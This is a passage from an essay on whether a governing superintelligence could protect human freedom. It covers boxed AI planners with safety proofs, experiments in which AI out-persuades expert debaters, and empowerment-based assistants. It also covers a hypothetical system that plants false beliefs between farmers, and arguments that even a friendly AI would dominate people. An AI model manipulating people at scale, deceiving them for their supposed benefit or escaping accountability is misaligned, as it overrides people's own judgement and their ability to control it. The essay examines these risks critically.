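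### Dalrymple's minimum

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and has led a British government research programme on AI safety, wanted to use Critch's boundaries as a minimum standard. His "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" is that there is some list of features people can understand, such as boundary violations, and keeping them all near zero would probably be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe. He would confine a superintelligence and let out only plans for limited tasks over limited periods. Each plan would come with a proof that it met safety criteria, including that it not violate people's natural boundaries. *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* describes this as a minimal morality for the first such systems, a reading Dalrymple endorsed.

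A boxed planner of this kind isn't a governor. But in 2023 Dalrymple also named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite goal for an early powerful AI, and a system that defends people has to act against their attackers. This again raises the question of whether respecting boundaries should be a side constraint or a goal. In the discussion of the 2023 compilation, one reader objected that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right even though it would have violated his boundaries. The compiler considered a rule to minimise net violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism.

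The standard covers less than most people would want from a powerful protector. It covers violence and pandemics, which come from outside a person's boundary, but not curing cancer, which grows inside it. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* likewise offers only safety, without promising a good life. A reader there put seven cases to Dalrymple, and the table compares his answer to each with what the ordinary non-coercion rule would probably imply.

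| Case | Does it cross a boundary? | Non-coercion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by talking | Probably not | Allowed |
| Destroying all her food sources without touching her | Almost surely not | Forbidden if they are hers |
| Keeping a cure from her when she is dying | Definitely not | Allowed, if there is no duty to rescue |
| Enclosing her house in concrete while she is inside | Probably | Forbidden |
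| Giving her food she would have bought anyway | Probably not | Allowed |
| Offering a bad trade that an advertisement has just primed her to accept | Definitely not | Allowed without fraud |
| Showing her the advertisement | Maybe | Allowed without fraud |

Dalrymple's test is whether an action makes a simplified model of a person less accurate. The model assumes that the outside world reaches her only through her senses and other normal channels, and that she can do what people typically can. Pouring the concrete makes the model less accurate because people can normally walk out to the street. He added that if she was already effectively a prisoner, more concrete would not count, because the model would become no less accurate.

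That makes the test depend on what is normal, much like the statistical baseline for threats. Nozick's slave owner beats his slave so regularly that another beating surprises nobody. Dalrymple could reply that his model describes a typical human being, whom nobody beats. This works where slavery is rare, but in a society where most people were slaves, he would need another reason to model them as free, most obviously that they ought to be free.

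### Food, water and scalpels

Dalrymple's answer about food shows how little a boundary around the body protects. He would also give the system a few positive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the air breathable. These would keep people alive but would not settle who owns anything. If two families find a spring in empty desert, whichever family fences it first crosses no boundary, because the water is outside everyone's body. A governor that took every unclaimed asteroid for itself would also cross no boundary.

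In another, worse case from the discussion of the compilation, an AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, although the AI has touched nobody. The compiler replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be theft. But the AI may never have promised anything, and a broken promise is hard to identify in a causal diagram.

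The boundary could extend to a person's house, fields and savings. In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a reader pointed out that culture, custom and local law decide where such boundaries run, and suggested using those the law already protects. This is practical advice for anyone who has to build something soon, but it means that the governor needs a register of property titles after all, and that two observers who disagree about property will no longer measure the same boundary. The same reader asked how much of a toxin one person may expose another to before it counts as a violation, given that everybody breathes out carbon dioxide. Zwolinski's question about smoke has the same form, and measuring influence in bits doesn't supply the threshold.

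Protecting boundaries is also difficult when people consent to have them crossed. Dalrymple noted that an overzealous protector would stop a surgeon from cutting through a patient's skin even if the patient had asked for the operation. He hoped that Critch could develop "boundary protocols", agreed procedures by which people open their boundaries to one another, but he did not know how to express them mathematically.

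Critch had earlier considered two single-celled creatures, Alex and Bailey, who open their membranes to exchange DNA. He models each creature's behaviour with a decision rule that takes the present states of its inside (V), active surface (A) and passive surface (P), and gives the probabilities of what V and A do next. If Bailey's own rule leads Bailey to open up, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it.

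The rule describes what Bailey does, whether or not it is good for Bailey. This is reasonable for a paramecium, which probably never reconsiders what it does. But a trusting man who hands his savings to a swindler also acts according to his decision rule, and so does Martin when he begs for the drug in March. To treat these cases differently from an ordinary purchase, the governor needs something like Feinberg's test of how voluntary a choice is, which the formalism does not provide.

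It would also need to record what people had agreed to. In Critch's example, you let an electrician into your house to repair a thermostat, and he hacks it to send messages from your email account. He is still doing electrical work in a house he had permission to enter, but you did not agree to the hack. A useful record would state who may cross a person's boundary, for what purpose and until when, and whether she can change her mind. A patient under anaesthetic can't withdraw her consent halfway through an operation, so somebody has to decide beforehand what the surgeon should do if he finds a second tumour.

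Some readers doubted that any definition of a boundary could be tight enough. One argued that Bob could hurt Steve without crossing his boundary by creating minds that Steve would care about and tormenting them without ever telling him. Those minds would have boundaries of their own that the governor would have to protect, which weakens the example. The reader's larger point is more troubling, because people can close only the gaps they think of, and an AI that wanted to harm Steve would think of others.

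### Fourteen minutes of conversation

Ordinary speech doesn't cross a boundary under Dalrymple's test. Speech would cross one only if it caused damage, as a deafening noise does, or went beyond what human senses and minds normally handle. He was unsure about advertising and called it a weak point of the whole idea. He thought boundaries needed separate criteria for psychological harm, including persuasion by a superhuman system.

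The ordinary non-coercion rule has the same gap. Suppose a governor calculates that a curfew would prevent many assaults in a town. The rule forbids it to impose the curfew by force but allows it to campaign for one. It could send each resident the argument most likely to persuade her and praise her good sense when she wavers. It could also offer to build a swimming pool if the curfew passes, which isn't a threat because the town had no claim to a pool. If the residents then vote for the curfew, the governor gets the result it wanted without coercing anyone.

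How well this would work depends on how persuasive an AI can be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral, non-political chat, without telling them whether their partner was human.

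The researchers gave the best human persuaders strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten policy issues that everyone argued about. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with the neutral chat.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Change in agreement |
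|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues supplied a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool showing what the AI would have said | 9.7 points |
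| AI systems | Instructions to persuade by giving information | 13 to 14 points, depending on which studies are pooled |

No individual human persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of humans. If 700 of a town's 1,000 voters opposed the curfew and all of them agreed to talk, an AI that did equally well would leave 636 people in favour, and human campaigners would leave between 468 and 538. These figures include people who would have changed their answer anyway, and they assume that all 300 original supporters remain in favour.

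The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted attitude change very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was giving them false information.

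This result is awkward for Dalrymple's test. The AI did what a well-read debater does, only faster, and had no hypnotic phrase or secret knowledge of the brain. Perhaps a 300-word reply in under a second is already outside the normal range of human conversation, so the test might count it as an invasion. But people read long articles every day, and that doesn't invade their boundaries.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving away real money is better evidence of persuasion than moving a slider, though participants had only a small amount at stake.

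Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. These methods could help a governor a great deal if it needed a town's support for one afternoon. To keep that support, it would have to keep talking, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

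The participants were volunteers from an online survey panel who talked by text to strangers, and many of them took part several times. An old friend or a salesman across a table might do much better than a debater. The chat software also prevented the humans from pasting in prepared answers. The results show that AI systems can persuade better than skilled people in one kind of conversation, but with an average shift of 13 points, they are far from able to talk anyone into anything. The results are a minimum estimate of how persuasive a governor would be, since it would be far more capable than the six models in these experiments and would know the people it was talking to.

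### What two AI companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models took part in these experiments, have written rules about influence for their chatbots. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, focuses on how Claude influences people. Under it, Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and avoid encouraging a dependence on it that they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

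The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on whose purpose the influence serves. The assistant must not steer users towards an agenda of its own through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or emphasising some views over others. OpenAI aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible, and commits not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation. The assistant may write a persuasive political essay for a general audience, but it should not tailor one to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

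In the town with the curfew, the rule against private agendas would barely constrain the governor. It tries to reduce assaults because its designers told it to, so it can truthfully say that it has no agenda of its own. The rule against tailored political messages would stop it from choosing a different argument for each resident. Anthropic's rule would forbid the flattery and any false claims, but it would allow 37 true and relevant facts in 15 minutes. It is hard to tell from the messages themselves whether that much information informs a person's reasoning or overwhelms it.

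Both documents are also instructions to a system that people can replace. A user who thinks a chatbot is manipulating her can close the window, ask a competitor's chatbot or complain to the company. A governor's subjects could do none of these things if it interpreted its rules loosely.

### If she knew how it was done

Anthropic's point about disclosure suggests a more general test, which is whether a person would object if she learned how someone had influenced her. Suppose Nadia opposed the town's curfew until she spent several evenings chatting online with a friendly neighbour who supported it. If she found out that the neighbour was the governor, she would surely be furious. If she had instead changed her mind after reading the town's crime figures, she would probably have no complaint. The test separates the two cases without a theory of rights or a measurement in bits.

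It also allows harmless tricks, which a flat ban on deception would forbid. For example, Nadia's friends may lie to her for a week about a surprise party, and she will thank them when she learns how they did it.

But Nadia may object to influence that was fair. Suppose the governor showed her accurate figures about attacks on hospital staff, and she later learned that it had chosen those figures because they tend to persuade nurses. She might feel manipulated. Teachers choose examples for their pupils in much the same way, and a governor that had to avoid every such objection could hardly explain anything.

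The opposite mistake is more dangerous. After ten years of patient flattery, Nadia might trust the governor so completely that she would approve of whatever it had done to her. Her approval would be a poor test of the governor's influence, because that influence produced it. The same might be true of Ruth in her religious colony. The governor could ask what Nadia would have said before the flattery began, but some of her views may have changed for good reasons since then, and it would have to separate those changes from the ones the flattery caused.

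Her answer also depends on how the system describes what it did. "I gave you some facts about safety" and "I tested 10,000 messages and sent you the ones that people like you cannot resist" could both accurately describe the same evening. A system that can talk Nadia into a curfew can probably also describe its methods in a way she accepts. Somebody else would have to write the description, preferably a person who opposed the curfew and had full access to the governor's records.

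In its usual form, the test also depends only on what Nadia would say, so the governor has to predict her answer. It would be safer to tell people and ask them. Before the vote, the governor's opponents could explain its methods to a few hundred randomly chosen residents, ask whether they objected and let them reconsider. If many of them changed their minds, the town could postpone the vote. Just labeling messages as AI-written would not be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

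Even an honest survey would miss a harm that appears only when everyone's conversations are considered together. Each resident might be content with her own conversation, which was accurate and polite. She might feel differently if she learned that the governor had held 1,000 such conversations in one evening, and that no opponent of the curfew could have reached more than a dozen people in that time.

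Dalrymple suggested a much stricter rule that would forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Less capable AI systems would examine every action the superhuman one proposed and reject any that amounted to a message. This would end the governor's campaign, but it would also stop the governor from warning Nadia that a bridge was about to collapse or telling her what its rules were. The governor's other actions would still influence people. If it repaired every street except the one where the curfew's opponents lived, the residents would understand that they were being punished for their opposition.

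A speed limit like the one in the persuasion experiments would be easier to live with. A governor under that limit could still give warnings and answer questions, and Nadia would have time to think between messages. But the governor could also have the same slow, courteous conversation with every other resident at once, and come back the next evening to anyone who still disagreed.

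## An AI told to enlarge people's options: can freedom be maximised?

Besides stopping people from interfering with one another, a governing superintelligence could remove obstacles and teach skills to give everyone as many options as possible, then let them choose. It could do this without knowing what anyone wanted, but it would need some way to tell whether people had more freedom than before, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one.

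### Is there an amount of freedom?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that each person should have the most extensive liberty compatible with a similar liberty for everyone else. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1973 that when liberties conflict, there is usually no sensible way to call one arrangement more extensive than another. Rawls's example was a debate with rules about who may speak and when. According to Hart, such rules remove the liberty to interrupt and protect the liberty to finish an argument, and people accept the exchange because they value the second liberty more, not because it gives them a greater amount of liberty.

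Hart also saw a dilemma for Rawls. Maximising every kind of liberty would mean giving up property and personal security, because laws against theft and assault restrict what people may do. Protecting only a list of important liberties would not settle disputes such as whether the state may stop people from harming themselves. A governor would face both problems.

Counting restrictions is a poor way to measure freedom. In 1979, the philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had far fewer traffic lights. A simple count would make Albania the freer country, because traffic lights stopped a London driver several times a day, while the ban might have stopped an Albanian believer only once a week, when he would have gone to worship.

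Hillel Steiner, a left-libertarian philosopher, went further and argued that liberty can pass from one person to another but its total never rises or falls. In his view, people are unfree to do something only if somebody else prevents it, and every action uses particular places and objects at particular times. If Edith controls a field this afternoon, she can keep Martin off it, and if she loses control, somebody else gains it. If Steiner is right, an instruction to maximise total liberty gives an AI no basis for choosing between policies, because the total is the same under all of them.

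This seems unlikely to hold in every case. A minefield that keeps everyone out, including the man who laid it, seems to destroy liberty without giving it to anybody. Steiner could answer that the man has used his control over the land to close it, but that is a strange description once the man has died.

Carter (1999), in *A measure of freedom*, pointed out that philosophers who talk of equalising, increasing or maximising freedom assume that it comes in amounts, and he defended that assumption. He measured freedom by the physical extent of the actions open to a person, without first judging which of them are worth doing. He also thought that freedom has a value beyond that of any particular option, partly because we don't know what we will want later. That is a good reason for a governor to keep options open even when nobody is using them.

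But some sets of options are nearly worthless. A shop with 20 brands of the same flour offers less choice than one with flour, rice and potatoes. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* says that both sides of the debate want a measure of freedom to reflect this difference. It argues that options add diversity only if they differ significantly, and that calling a difference significant is a value judgement. If so, Carter's measure needs the judgements it was supposed to avoid.

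### Freedom in bits

In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which needs only a model of causes and effects. It is the "channel capacity" from an agent's actions to its later situation. Engineers use that term for the most information a line can carry, and here the line runs from what someone does to what happens next:

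Empowerment(s) = max I(A ; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state after the last of them, and I measures information in bits, as in Critch's formula for infiltration. The maximum is over every way the agent might choose its actions. In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ n, where n is the number of different states the agent can reach.

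A woman in a lift with buttons for eight floors has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8. If the lift takes her to a random floor whichever button she presses, she has none, even though she might end up anywhere. She also has none if every button leads to the basement. If all the buttons work but she always presses the same one, she still has 3 bits, because empowerment depends on what she could do, unlike Critch's formula, which depended on what people actually did.

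Empowerment differs from negative liberty, since throwing a rope to the climber on his ledge would increase his empowerment but not his negative liberty. Everyone's empowerment could therefore grow even if Steiner is right that the total amount of negative liberty cannot.

### Two people and one key

Suppose Edith and Martin live in a building where most rooms are locked and there is only one key. If Edith keeps it, she can reach eight rooms and Martin can reach two. If they share it, they have to wait for each other, and each can reach four.

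| What the governor adds up | Edith keeps the key | They share it | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 8 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Edith keeps it |
| Bits | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Tie |
| Square roots of bits | 1.73 + 1 = 2.73 | 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 | They share it |

The governor knows everything about the building, so more intelligence would not help it choose which row to use. Adding up rooms counts every extra room equally, whoever gets it. Adding up bits counts every doubling equally, so going from one room to two is worth as much as going from four to eight. Taking square roots gives still more weight to the person with less. Choosing the measure is a political choice, like the disputed question of how much a gain in income to the poor should count against a loss to the rich.

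The result also depends on what counts as a separate state. Suppose one of the rooms that only a sole keyholder can reach is a library with 57 desks, and the governor counts each desk as a separate state. Edith could then reach 64 states, or 6 bits. Letting her keep the key now wins on total bits, by 7 to 4, and on square roots, by 3.45 to 2.83. The governor has changed its decision about who should have the key, even though nobody has built or unlocked anything.

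None of these sums depends on who owns the key. If Edith bought it honestly, a governor adding up square roots would still have a reason to make her share it. If it belonged to Martin and only Edith could make full use of it, a governor adding up rooms would have a reason to take it from him. So an instruction to maximise options can require the governor to start using force, just as an instruction to minimise coercion can. A side constraint against force would prevent this, but the governor could then enlarge people's options only in ways that took nothing from anyone.

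### Helpers that don't know the goal

Researchers first tested these measures with one assistant helping one person. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) began with a simulated person on a grid, surrounded by blocks too heavy for him to move. The assistant could move the blocks but wasn't told where he wanted to go. One version tried to infer his goal from his movements, and another simply increased his empowerment.

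With the person trapped in the centre of the grid, goal inference succeeded in all 100 trials when the assistant chose between two possible goals, one of them correct. It succeeded in 55 per cent of trials when the true goal was missing from the assistant's list, and in 50 per cent when the assistant considered every square. The assistant sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block until time ran out, which gave the assistant no new information. The empowerment version always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with about 2.6 under ideal goal inference.

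Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot that could not see the flags modified the players' commands. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that also received a small reward for empowerment. Computing real empowerment would have been too slow, so the researchers instead used the spread of the lander's final positions in ten random simulations. Players rated their control higher with the second copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of survey questions.

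When Du and colleagues made the empowerment reward too large, the copilot overrode the players and kept the lander hovering. A lander can still come down in many places while it is in the air, but not once it has landed. But people usually want options so that they can take one, which often means giving up the others.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) used simpler measures of choice, such as the number of states another agent can reach within a fixed number of steps. In one test, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open for another agent, the leader. In a second test, the leader had to reach an apple at the end of a narrow corridor. A helper that looked only a short distance ahead but gave weight to the future blocked the entrance, because an agent in a dead end has few places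 to go. A helper that looked further ahead left the entrance clear. On the same grid, a helper using Du and colleagues' method blocked the corridor at two of its three settings.

A governor that made the same mistake might have stopped Ruth from entering the colony when she was 25. A strict religious colony offers few options, however they are counted, so the governor would have had a reason to keep her out of the place she most wanted to be. Looking further ahead wouldn't necessarily help, because the colony might offer few options for the rest of her life.

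In larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues measured the leader's "immediate choice", which is how evenly its next move is spread among the possibilities. In a game where two agents had to collect apples together, the leader scored 55 per cent of the maximum with a cooperative partner and 19 per cent with a random one, and it collected far more apples with the cooperative partner. A helper trained only to raise this score did about as well as one trained on the leader's own rewards. But this kind of measure can confuse freedom with indecision, because a woman walking straight to the job she loves scores lower than one who can't decide which way to turn.

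### The bystander

An AI that helps one person may reduce someone else's options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed three agents on a five-by-five grid: a user, an assistant trained to help the user, and a bystander with its own goals. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal. They counted a bystander as disempowered if its actions influenced its future less than they would have with an assistant that moved at random.

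| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses, assistant maximises user's empowerment | Bystander loses, assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The percentages show how often the bystander lost influence, not how much it lost. They don't rise steadily with the assistant's abilities, and the assistant's objective mattered most when the assistant had the most abilities. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise around the user's goal. The other assistant had already allowed for these movements, because its calculation of the user's options assumed that the bystander would move at random.

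In some layouts, the assistant stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In one, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. Whether leaving the box there counts as harm depends on the baseline, as it does with threats and offers. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by accident, so one that leaves the box alone looks worse than that. But it leaves the bystander no worse off than having no assistant would.

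This study used "effective" empowerment, which uses people's actual behaviour and drops the maximum from the formula. That makes it easier to calculate, but a man who always takes the same route to work scores zero, even if many other streets are open to him.

The obvious remedy is to count the bystander too. Yang and colleagues took 106 layouts where a user-focused assistant had disempowered the bystander, and trained another assistant to maximise the two agents' total empowerment. The bystander's influence rose in 52 per cent of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The researchers gave both agents equal weight and acknowledged that there was no correct answer about whom to put first, but a governing AI would have to choose weights for everybody.

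### Protecting the last choice

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, have tried to choose the weights in a principled way. Their 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, defines a person's power in terms of her chance of reaching each goal she might have. Heitzig and Potham square each chance, add up the squares and take the base-2 logarithm. Squaring favours options she can rely on. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, she has 1 bit of power. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, she can reach any given outcome with a chance of one half. The squares then add up to 1, which gives her 0 bits.

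The system gives each person a penalty of 2^(−ξW) and tries to keep the total low. W is the person's power in bits, and ξ sets how strongly the system avoids inequality. The paper sets ξ to 1, so each penalty is one divided by the number of that person's reliable options. If Edith keeps the key, the total is 1/8 + 1/2, or 0.625. If she and Martin share it, the total is 1/4 + 1/4, or 0.5, so this system would make them share.

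The formula was meant to protect a person's last choice. If Martin goes from two options to one, his penalty rises from 0.5 to 1. Edith's penalty can't fall by 0.5 if she already has at least two options, so no gain to her could offset his loss. But this protection works only between two people. If Edith and Nadia both start with two options, giving each five would outweigh Martin's loss.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the general condition from a set of axioms: a person's last choice is safe against gains to k other people, each starting with two options, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting Martin against everyone else in a world of 8 billion people would require a ξ of about 33. At that setting, the system would reduce everybody else from eight options to two if this raised one helpless man from 0 bits to 0.2. Heitzig and Potham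 accept that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But a right that depends on how many people would gain from violating it is not a side constraint, however large ξ is.

The formula also assumes a fixed list of people. Each new person adds a penalty, so a child's birth would worsen the total even if she had a million options. If people were removed from the list when they died, killing them would improve the total. A designer could keep the dead on the list and ignore births, but that choice would be based on a view about future people, not on a measurement of freedom. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems to arise when the system operates on a very large scale.

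The only experiment in the 2025 paper had one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without knowing where the person wanted to go. This supports the measure of individual power, but an experiment with one person could not test the weighing of one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham don't want a system to maximise the measure, because the measure will almost certainly miss something important about power. They would have the robot favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. The measure also omits the power that the robot gains for itself.

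### People who want fewer options

In Heitzig and Potham's model, a woman choosing from a long menu of options often picks something she didn't want. The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is how reliably she picks what she wants and ζ is the power to which the formula raises each chance, here 2. If β is also 2, the best menu has about six items, and she gets what she wants roughly 60 per cent of the time. If 100 items were available, a system maximising ordinary empowerment would offer her all of them, and she would get what she wants only 7 per cent of the time.

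Other people want fewer options for reasons unrelated to confusion. A night clerk at a petrol station may be safer if she doesn't know the combination to the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten her. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982) that a new option can also bring responsibility and pressure. Once the clerk is free to work on Sundays, her employer can ask why she doesn't. Plain empowerment would count knowing the combination as a gain, but Heitzig and Potham's measure could account for some of these drawbacks because it uses a model of how other people, including robbers, will behave.

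The hardest people to serve are those who prefer fewer options. Suppose a group of monks settled in a remote valley because no road leads there. A governor maximising their options would build one. Nobody would have to use it, but the monks would no longer live in a place that is hard to leave, which is what they wanted. A measure designed to ignore people's actual goals gives this wish no special weight.

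Heitzig and Potham's system might do better if the monks told it not to build the road. A valley without a road is one of the outcomes people might want, and a system that ignored the order would make that outcome impossible. It would probably ask them to confirm the order first. In the paper's example, a patient person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time. By my calculation from the paper's formula, asking for one confirmation raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96, while a second confirmation lowers it slightly. Asking again is sensible when someone may have misspoken, but it would not help if the monks disagreed among themselves.

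Commitments cause a different problem, because they close some options in order to open others. Suppose Nadia can buy a house only if a bank lends her the money, and the bank will lend only if it can make her repay. The loan gives her a new option but takes away many others once she signs. If the governor recalculated everyone's power each morning, it would find that cancelling her debt added a lot to her power and took very little from the bank's shareholders. It would cancel the debt, and the bank would then refuse the next person who needed a loan.

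A governor that looked further ahead would anticipate this and promise to enforce loans. Heitzig and Potham prove a related result for one perfectly rational person. A robot that can commit itself in advance generally gives her more power by doing so, because she can plan around what it will do. But the governor's promise has value only if the governor keeps it even when breaking it would give Nadia more options. It would then be using force to limit her options, although its purpose is to enlarge them. The same applies to requests for self-binding like Martin's.

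Heitzig and Potham expect that the system might also give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would leave them less able to get what they want. Suppose two farmers maintain a dam together, and each would stop working if he knew that the other was about to. The system could tell each of them that the other was committed to the job. Both farms would stay dry, and both men would have more options than if they had known the truth, but either might be furious to find out. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for leaving people with inaccurate beliefs about each other, but someone would have to decide how many options to give up for the sake of the truth.

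Finally, some options are dangerous to other people. Heitzig and Potham predict, without a formal analysis, that their system would give someone the means to harm herself only if it estimated that she almost certainly wouldn't use them to do so, and would give her the means to harm others even less readily. Suppose Edith and Martin each have eight options and a knife would give Edith a ninth. With ξ at 1, her penalty would fall from 1/8 to 1/9, or by about 0.014. If she killed Martin, his would rise from 1/8 to 1, or by 0.875. A system that compared only these expected changes would give her the knife if it estimated the chance that she would kill him at less than 1.6 per cent.

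The calculation is the same if Edith already owns the knife. At a 2 per cent risk, the system would take it from her, although she has not attacked or threatened anyone. If it applied this threshold to a whole town, it would disarm 49 harmless people for every murderer. Rothbard objected to this kind of advance coercion.

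## The kind master: whether unused power already makes people unfree

A governor could leave Edith's knife and everything else she owns alone for her whole life, yet still be able to take them whenever it chose. By the standard of negative liberty, she has lost nothing, because nobody is interfering with her. But philosophers in the republican tradition (which has Roman roots and is not named for the American party) hold that people are unfree if they live at someone else's mercy, even if that someone is kind.

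Their standard example is a slave whose owner never interferes with him. He can get up when he likes and choose his own work, but only because his owner lets him, and a change in the owner's mood could end that. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, compares the slave to someone who constantly praises a belligerent spouse to avoid an outburst. Nobody is stopping this person from doing anything, but fear of the spouse's temper affects what they say all day.

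Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to revive the tradition, gave three conditions for domination in 1997. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled".

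Some interference passes this test. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she keeps the key for that day, she interferes with him on terms he set. If she kept it because she thought drink was bad for him, she would dominate him, even if she was right. Martin's request to be kept from the drug would resemble this arrangement only if he could make the governor stop by giving a day's notice.

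A governor that enforced the non-coercion rule would free the slave from his owner at once. The owner could still give orders, but he could no longer hit the slave or drag him back. Pettit thinks a state that protects people from one another creates a new problem, because it becomes a power over all of them. The governor would have the same problem in an extreme form. The former slave and his former owner would be equals, and both would depend on the governor's goodwill.

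### Pets of a friendly machine

In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said of a future in which computers had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that most people who worry about this future have tried to solve the wrong problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence will be friendly. Sparrow thinks that if they succeeded, people would be like slaves with a kind owner, well treated but still owned.

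Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only in our interest. A defender might reply that such power would not be arbitrary, but power that follows people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it when it stopped doing so. The same problem remains if the AI asks people what they want and then carries out their decisions, like a civil service. A government has to listen to its citizens partly because they can ultimately overthrow it, and people who write about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one.

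Another reply is that engineers would build the AI so that it never wanted to act against people. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of republican ideas, but holds that people would still be dominated, since the AI could harm them if it wanted to. Their freedom would be safe only if its design made it unable to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a system with that limit would count as an agent. Making its motives permanent would also preserve any mistake in its idea of what is good for people.

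Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He argues that nobody could do this with a superintelligence, and that people would have a strong incentive to please it, much as pets please their owners. People would also find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. He concludes that if AI research might really produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider doing the research.

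Sparrow doesn't compare this with the domination people already live under, though he mentions that many women and employees know what it is like when somebody can interfere with them at will. A governor could take that power away from every violent husband, and a woman married to one might reasonably prefer a distant master who has never hurt anyone to the one she lives with. She would still have a master, so this wouldn't refute Sparrow, but she might be less willing than he is to give up the research.

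### As solid as physical law

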